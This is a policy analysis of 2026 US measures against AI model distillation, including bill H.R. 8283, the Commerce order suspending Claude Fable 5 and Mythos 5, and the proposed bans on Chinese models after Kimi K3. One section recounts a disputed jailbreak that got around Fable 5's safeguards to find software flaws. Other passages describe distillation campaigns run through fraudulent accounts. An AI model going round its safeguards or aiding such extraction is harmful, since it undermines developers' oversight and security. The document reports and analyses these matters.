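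The bill's timetable might let the original suspects escape some of its measures. The attackers list covers attacks "in the past year." If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the assessment could have taken until June 2027, when the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed would have been more than a year old. Read literally, the compulsory Entity List vote also covers only offenders identified after the first assessment. But the power to block property extends to those named in the first assessment, and the Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List without a new law.

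The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to IAPS's follow-up memo on *AI Distillation Attacks*. Huizenga's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) moved duties from the State Department to Commerce but did not change the definition of an attack. In June he filed the text again, with Commerce in charge, as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), to try to attach it to the annual defence bill. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, while the Senate's version was stalled. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes several of the technology provisions but doesn't mention model theft. H.R. 8283 had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

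Other bills followed. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a bill to make it easier for AI companies to share information about security threats (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). The obstacle was antitrust law, which left competitors unsure what they could lawfully tell one another. The Senate's BLADE Act, announced in August, aims to deter foreign actors from taking the capabilities of American models (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). In October, Johnson reported on a bill to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on distillation attacks (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Helping hosts to defend themselves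 carries less risk for open-weight users than sanctions do, although stricter defences can still shut out researchers.

### Three cases under the bill

The wording of H.R. 8283 leads to some surprising results. The table applies it to a laboratory that uses fake accounts, a university that trains a model on outputs it has paid for, and a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model whose developer has been accused of distillation.

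| Who does what | Is it an extraction attack? | Do the penalties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory distils Claude through fake accounts | Yes | Yes |
| An American laboratory does the same | Yes | No |
| An American university trains on outputs in breach of the host's terms | Yes | No |
| A Canadian university does the same | Yes | Yes |
| Either university trains with the host's permission | No | No |
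| An American startup fine-tunes the accused developer's model | No | Not directly |

The bill's sponsors had the foreign laboratory in mind, and the bill clearly covers it. The American laboratory falls outside the bill only because entities of concern must be foreign. A court might still find that the American laboratory had committed fraud or broken its contract.

The university's legal risk depends on its nationality and whether it had the host's permission, even if it paid for the outputs. The Canadian university is at risk because the bill counts any foreign person who conducts an extraction attack as an entity of concern, even one from a friendly country. Officials probably wouldn't sanction it for training a small research model, but the definition doesn't prevent them. Hosts generally forbid customers to build competing products, but it is debatable whether such a clause "specifically"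 prohibits training another model. If the university bought a finished dataset and never queried the model, the seller seems the more likely offender.

The startup has not queried a closed American model, so it has not committed an attack. Neither an accusation against the developer nor the developer's appearance on the public list of attackers changes anything for the startup. The Entity List would restrict what the startup could send to the developer, but not its use of weights it had already downloaded. Blocking sanctions are the main danger, because they would stop the startup from paying the developer for support or hosted access and make it unclear whether it could keep using a model under the developer's licence. IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials", which might protect a free download, but the bill does not address whether model weights qualify.

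### The case for penalties

In March, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued for government action in *AI Distillation Attacks*, on the grounds that companies cannot solve the problem alone. Blocking accounts doesn't deter a laboratory that expects to gain far more than it loses, and proxy services earn more as they let more traffic through. IAPS also sees a military interest, citing research on the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models.

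It recommended that the government consider adding the responsible laboratories to the Entity List. It also recommended assessing sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires the President to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from serious theft of trade secrets. Finally, it recommended that NIST explore a framework of minimum defences, chiefly to help smaller hosts and resellers that lack the expertise to protect themselves.

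The argument about incentives is strong, because more bans will not deter a laboratory if a banned account costs almost nothing to replace. The military argument is weaker. Evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models doesn't show that anything taken from Claude made them more useful, and DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths, and IAPS cites no military use of MiniMax's models. IAPS acknowledges disagreement about how serious the threat is, and defends its proposals as a precaution.

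The 2022 law is also an uncertain tool. IAPS acknowledges that treating a model's outputs in aggregate as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation. Just Security therefore proposes setting the law aside at first and starting with the Entity List, then narrower sanctions, and blocking the laboratories' property only if they continued. This would give them a reason to stop at each stage. Just Security also warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

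Other supporters claim more than the evidence supports. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed H.R. 8283, says that China evades chip controls by distilling American models "instead of training its own." Distillation is a way of training a model, and Anthropic itself says that doing it on this scale takes advanced chips.

### A Chinese reply

The May essay from Fudan University in Shanghai replies that American companies are presenting a normal industry practice as theft. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, were both trained on the outputs of GPT-family models or on users' conversations with them. The essay also points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had acquired. It argues that distillation can't account for DeepSeek's more efficient model designs or replace reinforcement learning, in which a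 model improves by trial and error.

These points count against Anthropic's broader claim that Chinese progress depends on American models. They do less to answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts, which the essay mentions but never rebuts. Alpaca and Vicuna show that researchers commonly train on a closed model's outputs, but not that using thousands of false identities to get those outputs is common.

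Fudan's most striking example is Cursor, an American coding company. In March, developers discovered that its Composer 2 model was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which Cursor had not mentioned at launch. Cursor trained the published weights further rather than copying outputs from a restricted service, so Fudan is wrong to present this as an American company distilling a Chinese model. The case still shows how closely the two countries' industries are connected. By Cursor's account, about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base.

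The essay predicts that American restrictions would raise Chinese developers' costs at first but push them towards deeper innovation. In Interconnects, Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's similar argument that laboratories dependent on distillation may never learn the techniques needed to take the lead.

### How the measures could reach open weights

Lambert makes the main case against a broad crackdown. He wants American companies to be able to stop the Chinese laboratories' conduct, but he objects to the phrase "distillation attack", which he thinks will make a standard technique sound criminal. He would call the conduct jailbreaking or abuse. He also has a stake in the matter, because the Olmo models he works on at Ai2 rely on distillation. Measures against distillation could harm lawful users of open weights in four ways.

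A legal definition could cover ordinary practice. Lambert says that Olmo is distilled from a mix of open and closed models, and that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered, "Partly." Under H.R. 8283, Nemotron's use of open-weight teachers would be lawful. For Olmo's use of closed models and xAI's use of OpenAI's, the question would be whether each developer had followed the host's terms, but the penalties could not apply to either because both are American. Lambert's example of the PDF converter is harder. Under the bill, the question would be whether the GPT queries behind the converter broke OpenAI's terms, but it is unclear how the bill would treat the third model, which was trained on the converter's output and whose developer may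 never have used GPT.

One fix is to make deception a requirement of the offence. Maldonado (2026), *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but asks for targeted changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes proposals to limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. This narrower offence would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described but not the Canadian university. The report also says the government should publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names. This seems a modest request, since the bill lets the accusing companies keep the confidential information they supply out of the published list.

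Penalties on a developer could also affect the downstream users of its models. Entity listing alone has not had this effect. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, now known as Z.AI, in January 2025, and the company was still publishing open weights in 2026. Blocking a developer's property would be more serious. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that they would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for American firms with products built on Chinese open-weight models. It recommends general licences (standing permissions for specified dealings) and time to wind down arrangements. A general licence for people who use published weights without paying the developer would remove much of the risk, but H.R. 8283 doesn't require one.

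Compliance work is a third concern. Neither the memorandum nor H.R. 8283 requires open-weight developers to document where their training data came from, but cloud companies and business customers could demand it as assurance that a model had no connection with a sanctioned developer. Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes a small Qwen model on a public dataset of 100,000 answers, some from Claude and some from Kimi. The volunteer cannot find out whether the person who collected the Claude answers, or Kimi's developer, obeyed Anthropic's terms. A large company could replace the dataset or pay lawyers to assess the risk, while the volunteer might take the model down. Lambert expects academics and smaller companies to suffer most if Chinese open-weight models become unusable in the United States. He estimates that it would take more than six months to build replacements and get them widely adopted,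 by which time many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects.

The fourth route needs no legislation, because hosts can tighten their own terms and checks. Anthropic's tighter checks on educational and research accounts are an early example. The company is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without affecting legitimate customers. This may be difficult when a university and a fraudster ask for the same kind of answer. Even researchers who don't train models could look suspicious, because a team testing a model's coding ability sends thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill, which is close to Anthropic's description of an attack.

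Lambert says that hosts have rarely enforced their bans on building competing models, and that open-source developers once worried a lot about losing API access. H.R. 8283 would strengthen those bans by treating breaches of certain clauses as extraction attacks. A host could then widen the legal definition by rewriting its terms of service. Researchers could instead use open-weight models as teachers, as Nvidia did for Nemotron, unless sanctions had already made the Chinese ones too risky to use.

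## The export order on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026, while Congress was still considering penalties for distillation, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to restrict two hosted AI models by name, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order lasted 18 days and did not apply to any open-weight model, but it raised legal questions that also affect how far export law could restrict open-weight models.

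### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April, Anthropic shared an earlier version of Mythos with selected organisations and warned that its ability to find software flaws made a wider release too risky, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. It offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, only to vetted users.

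Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a given export. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff and people in the United States on temporary visas. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

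On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. For a few days, the version with fewer safeguards was back in use while the one with more stayed off. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were, which only a host can control.

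Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

### A disputed jailbreak

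In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). An official gave a similar account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

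Another possible reason is much less certain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reports a claim by one anonymous source that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would find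 one. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new model.

Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 security professionals, and later more than 100, backed it in an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media quotes them as saying that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They said that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi could all do what the jailbreak had made possible. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, added in *On Fable and Export Controls* that the shutdown hurt defenders, because many of the volunteers who use such models to secure open-source software are not American.

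If the signatories were right about Kimi, the government had shut down a monitored model while anyone could download an unmonitored one that could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. Their comparison did not cover Mythos 5, however. Alex Stamos, who led the letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. Kimi was therefore a good reason to doubt the order on Fable 5, but it cast much less doubt on the order on Mythos 5.

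How much Kimi matters also depends on the purpose of the control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two approaches. Under the marginal-risk test, the government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something new. The other approach restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models already have it. Hoefer points out that this second approach is easier to administer, because officials don't have to track what every other model can do. It would also cover far more open-weight models, since few of them are the first to acquire a given ability.

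The Commerce Department did not say which approach it was taking. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability and whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

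### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Commerce Department require a licence for any item covered by those regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries will get it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for using the provision. But the firm knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person in the world.

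The other authority, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this authority before. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that they said the section required. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

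Whatever authority it used, the department also had to show that using a hosted model is an export. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the weights stay on the host's servers and the programmer receives only an answer. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that the bureau still has them on its website.

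Now suppose the programmer moves to Seattle on a temporary visa. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a release has to reveal the technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access is not enough. The programmer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has released.

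Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts the department will respond that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because users can train their own models on Fable's outputs. Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would support this argument.

The essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run and people can hardly read. An engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, though the work is slow and difficult. The regulations nevertheless exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a model's answer should not count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible.

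This is a good argument, but the exclusion applies only to foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export. The analogy therefore helps the programmer in Seattle more than the one in Toronto, who has to rely on the advisory opinions. The facts also weaken the distillation argument. Distillation takes a very large number of answers, and the White House had conceded in April that the resulting models do not match the original. The risk of distillation might justify limits on bulk use, but it is a poor reason to stop someone from asking a single question.

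Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of a user who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system, where the user clearly does receive something. But this theory would support controlling dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. It would also be of little use against open weights, because a downloaded model writes its answers on the user's own computer and the developer sends nothing.

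### Congress and the courts

Congress was already considering a bill that would give the department clearer authority over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). According to Baker McKenzie, the bill would let the department control remote access to American goods, software and technology when their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The main concern was that Chinese companies were using restricted AI chips through cloud services. In late June, the bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

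Critics of the order took the bill as evidence that the department did not yet have this power. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, had said so in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). The bill is reasonable evidence of how lawmakers understood existing law, although a court would probably give more weight to the department's own advisory opinions. Even if it became law, the bill would do little about open weights, because it covers remote access to export-controlled items and published weights generally are not controlled.

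Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). It had been building Fable 5 into its products. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covered access to a hosted model (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes the second argument). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. No ruling is publicly known, so it remains unclear whether the department had the power to issue the order.

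The department may not need to win in court to limit the release of models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In the same month as the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A company that expects to lose weeks of sales fighting an order in court has good reason to agree to such a request.

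The order also gave customers a reason to prefer open weights. Lawfare reports that the defence contractor Palantir began urging customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". A government that shuts off hosted models without warning may push users towards models that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

### Published weights

Transferring weights is a much clearer export than answering a prompt. If the programmer in Toronto downloads a model from an American company, the model itself crosses the border. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export law. The AI Diffusion Rule had listed weights as a technology. Under that classification, giving unpublished weights to the programmer in Seattle could also be a deemed export.

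Publication changes this, because the published exclusion that limited the AI Diffusion Rule applies here too. The exclusion, in section 734.7 of the regulations, takes effect once someone has made technology or software available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Weights that anyone can download and share clearly qualify. Weights under a licence that forbids some uses but lets people pass them on probably qualify too. Weights that a developer shares only with vetted partners, who must keep them confidential, do not. If an American company released a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, the department could therefore intervene at any point before the last stage.

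Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might itself have used this exclusion because Fable 5 was widely available. That seems doubtful because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy. As under the AI Diffusion Rule, then, a company is legally safer giving its model away than keeping it.

The department could change this exclusion, because it is a regulation and not a statute. The exclusion already omits some published encryption software unless the publisher meets certain conditions, and since 2020 it has also omitted files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, even if they are posted online. The department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of especially dangerous models. Mayer Brown proposes a public control based on the technical features that worry the government, using a classification reserved for items not yet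 on the main control list. Developers would then at least know the limit before they spent money on training.

The government could also impose sanctions under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the penalties in H.R. 8283, but that law exempts informational materials. Congress added the exemption with books and films in mind and later extended it to electronic formats. In 2020, two federal courts relied on it to block parts of the first Trump administration's TikTok ban.

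It is an open question whether the protection for informational materials covers model weights. Weights are a file of numbers that people copy and share, which makes them look like information, but they also do work, as a machine does. It would be awkward for the government to argue that weights are not information, because the export statute defines technology as "information" necessary to develop, produce or use something. Legion raised the informational-materials argument about Fable 5, but it is harder to make for that model than for open-weight models because Fable 5 stays on a server.

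Even if weights qualify, the protection limits sanctions but not controls under the Export Control Reform Act. Harvard Law Review also describes it as covering materials that already exist, so it would protect someone who downloads a finished model better than someone who pays the developer to customise one.

### The free-speech argument

Developers could also argue that publishing weights is speech. The precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. He extended his challenge to the Commerce Department's rules when the government moved encryption under them, according to a filing archived by the digital rights group EFF. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his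 favour, holding that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction on speech before publication) because officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or prompt court review.

The appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in early 2000, before the rehearing. That year, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but that the government may still regulate what the code does if it has a strong enough reason. In an earlier case, *Karn v. Department of State*, a judge in Washington had instead upheld a control on a disk of encryption code, although the government allowed anyone to export a book with the same code printed in it.

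The debates after these lawsuits did not fully settle whether the government can control intangible code, because the government loosened its rules before the Supreme Court could consider the question. Hoefer overstates the outcome in saying they settled that it can.

The encryption cases would help an open-weight developer most in challenging the government's procedure. If the department used an is-informed letter to stop a company from publishing weights, it would do much of what the 1999 panel objected to. The letter would be private, take effect at once and follow no published standard, and officials could change its terms at any time.

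They would help less with the weights themselves. The panel protected source code because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads billions of learned numbers that way, so in that respect weights are more like object code. Researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might well accept that this is expression. It could still uphold a narrow control based on what the model can do, especially if the government had tested the model and allowed the developer to appeal. Developers who make the free-speech argument are therefore more likely to win a fair process than a right to publish any model they like.

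### The day before and the day after

Suppose an American company plans to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department sends it the same letter Anthropic received.

If the letter arrives on Tuesday, the weights will still be private, so the exclusion for published material will not yet apply. The department also won't have to argue that answering a prompt is an export. Foreigners can use a public download page, and the company can't screen them out any better than Anthropic could, so it would have to postpone the release. As long as nobody leaks the weights, the department could use the delay to test the model, and the company could try to make its safeguards harder to remove.

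The company could still challenge the letter. It could argue that uploading the weights is the publication that the exclusion protects, and that a government order not to publish is a prior restraint. It could also object, as Mayer Brown did in Anthropic's case, that a provision about military intelligence in a few countries does not justify a worldwide ban. These are serious arguments, but resolving them would take time, and the weights would remain private unless a court suspended the order.

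A delay would also prevent lawful users from running the model privately, adapting it or studying its weights. The company could give copies to Americans who promised not to share them, but that would not be an open-weight release. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would also affect a company's foreign researchers, who may be best able to fix the problem. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies for such a situation.

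If the letter arrives on Thursday, thousands of people may already have the weights. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items covered by the export regulations, and the exclusion for published material means these weights are no longer covered. The department could ask the company to remove its download page, and the company might agree, which would slow down casual users. The department could also still restrict things the company had not published, such as an improved version of the model or private technical help for a foreign customer, but it could not recover the copies people had already downloaded. Even if the department had already written an exception to the exclusion, the main effect on Thursday would be to stop law-abiding people from sharing the weights, and an attacker could still keep a copy.

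Neither letter would do much about a model like Kimi. Its developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company and can publish the weights without exporting anything from the United States. The department could claim authority over a foreign model made with American technology or chips, as the AI Diffusion Rule tried to do, but it would have trouble enforcing an order in Beijing. To keep Americans from using Kimi, the government would have to restrict its import or use, which export controls do not do.

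## Kimi K3 and the proposed bans, July and August 2026

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Within a week, US officials had accused Moonshot of copying Fable to build it, and the press had reported that the administration might try to stop American companies from using Chinese models. The measures under discussion differed greatly in how they would have affected K3's American users.

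### The model and the accusations

Moonshot first offered K3 as a hosted model, then published the weights on 27 July along with tools for running it efficiently. Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) reported that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model so far. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable. Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models, and K3 did much worse than them at hacking in a joint British and American test.

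On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones. Kratsios was more specific the next day, writing on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale without being noticed. According to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, Kratsios also alleged that the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used additional computing power in Thailand.

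Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

Almost all the public evidence was the officials' own statements. The watermarks Bessent cited could be markers deliberately hidden in a model's outputs, or phrases that a model trained on those outputs had picked up. The internet contains a lot of text written by American models, so even a clear match would not prove that Moonshot had used false accounts. Anthropic had published more about Moonshot in February, but the exchanges it described took place months before Fable 5 existed.

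The dates also count against the specific claim about Fable. The public could use Fable 5 for about three days in June and another fifteen in July before K3 appeared. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Lambert's conclusion that Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Lambert builds open models, but according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and has criticised open weights, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Moonshot might still have used Fable for a last round of fine-tuning, or had undisclosed earlier access. K3 might also owe a good deal to distillation from older Claude models, in which case Kratsios would have been right that Moonshot used distillation but wrong about which model it distilled.

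The chip allegation is a separate matter. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used, and the Bureau of Industry and Security opened an investigation into whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips. Smuggling servers into China would break American export law whether or not the model trained on them was open. In July it was less clear whether renting chips in Thailand was legal, and the Commerce Department later wrote a new rule to restrict it.

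### Reports of a de facto ban

Two days before Kratsios's post, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) had described four measures that officials considered in 2025, according to unnamed sources:

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List;
- a security advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office, which would have discouraged companies from using the laboratories' models;
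- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach;
- Commerce Department rules against Chinese open-source models, based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and the sources said support for a ban was growing again. One source expected procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models, an approach "slower and more durable" than a formal ban. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department commented.

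In June, Reuters had given a different reason for the lack of listings. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department delayed the listings to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). Both accounts may be true. But if trade diplomacy was the main obstacle, worse relations with China could lead to listings without any new evidence about a model.

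In public, the administration tried to distinguish legitimate distillation from theft. Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies conducted covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to stealing intellectual property. Kratsios again defended legitimate distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted these statements as a way to act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general. It remained unclear how the administration would treat a developer that broke a host's terms on a large scale but deceived nobody.

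In August the White House published an AI framework that relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and does not cover open models. Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### What each measure would do to an American user

Suppose an American software company downloaded K3 on 28 July and runs it on servers in its own building, while a competitor pays to use K3 through an American cloud company that hosts it. The measures under discussion would affect the software company and its competitor roughly as follows.

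| Measure | Company with its own servers | Company that rents access |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation of Moonshot | Can keep using K3 | Can probably keep using K3 |
| Blocking sanctions on Moonshot | Cannot pay Moonshot; continued use uncertain | May lose access if the host needs Moonshot's permission |
| Ban under the rules on foreign information technology | Depends on the wording | Likely to lose access |
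| Cloud companies stop hosting K3 | No effect | Loses access |

An Entity List designation would restrict American access to a model that anyone can download less than Axios suggested, as Stout points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Axios said a designation would effectively cut off access without a licence, but Z.AI had been on the list for a year and a half when Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July break-in. If Moonshot were on the list, the software company would need a licence to send it private code or technical help. The company could probably still publish an improvement for everyone, because the controls exclude published material.

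Blocking sanctions would leave the software company, like the startup under H.R. 8283, unable to pay for support and unsure whether it could keep using the model.

Sanctions on Moonshot would affect hosts more immediately. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Sanctions would normally prohibit that agreement, so large American cloud providers could lose the right to offer K3 even though the weights would remain free to download.

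Some narrower sanctions would spare both companies. The phased plan that Just Security published earlier in the year would order American cloud providers not to rent training capacity to listed laboratories. The plan would also block the property of executives and engineers involved in the campaigns, and of the people who ran the proxy accounts, before blocking that of the laboratories.

The rules on foreign information technology are the most direct way to restrict use inside the United States. They come from the Commerce Department's Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme. In June 2024 the department used them to prohibit the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and its software had privileged access to customers' computers. In January 2025 it prohibited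 a whole category, certain technology for connected cars from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. An order on K3 could name Moonshot, or cover Chinese models in general and set limits by use.

It is unclear whether either kind of order would cover a copy on a private server. Stout says these orders target transactions, services and distribution channels. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a model locally, or to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved. The reasoning about Kaspersky also applies poorly to K3 on a machine with no internet connection, because Moonshot cannot see or change anything there. It applies better if the software company lets K3 act as an agent with permission to read files and run commands.

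The loss of cloud hosting would matter more than the table suggests, because few organisations own machines large enough to run K3. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, many times what a single AI chip holds. The executive order considered in 2025 could have had a similar effect to a hosting ban. No host can guarantee that a model is free of hidden flaws, so cautious hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models to avoid liability. Microsoft currently leaves this risk with its customers. It states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

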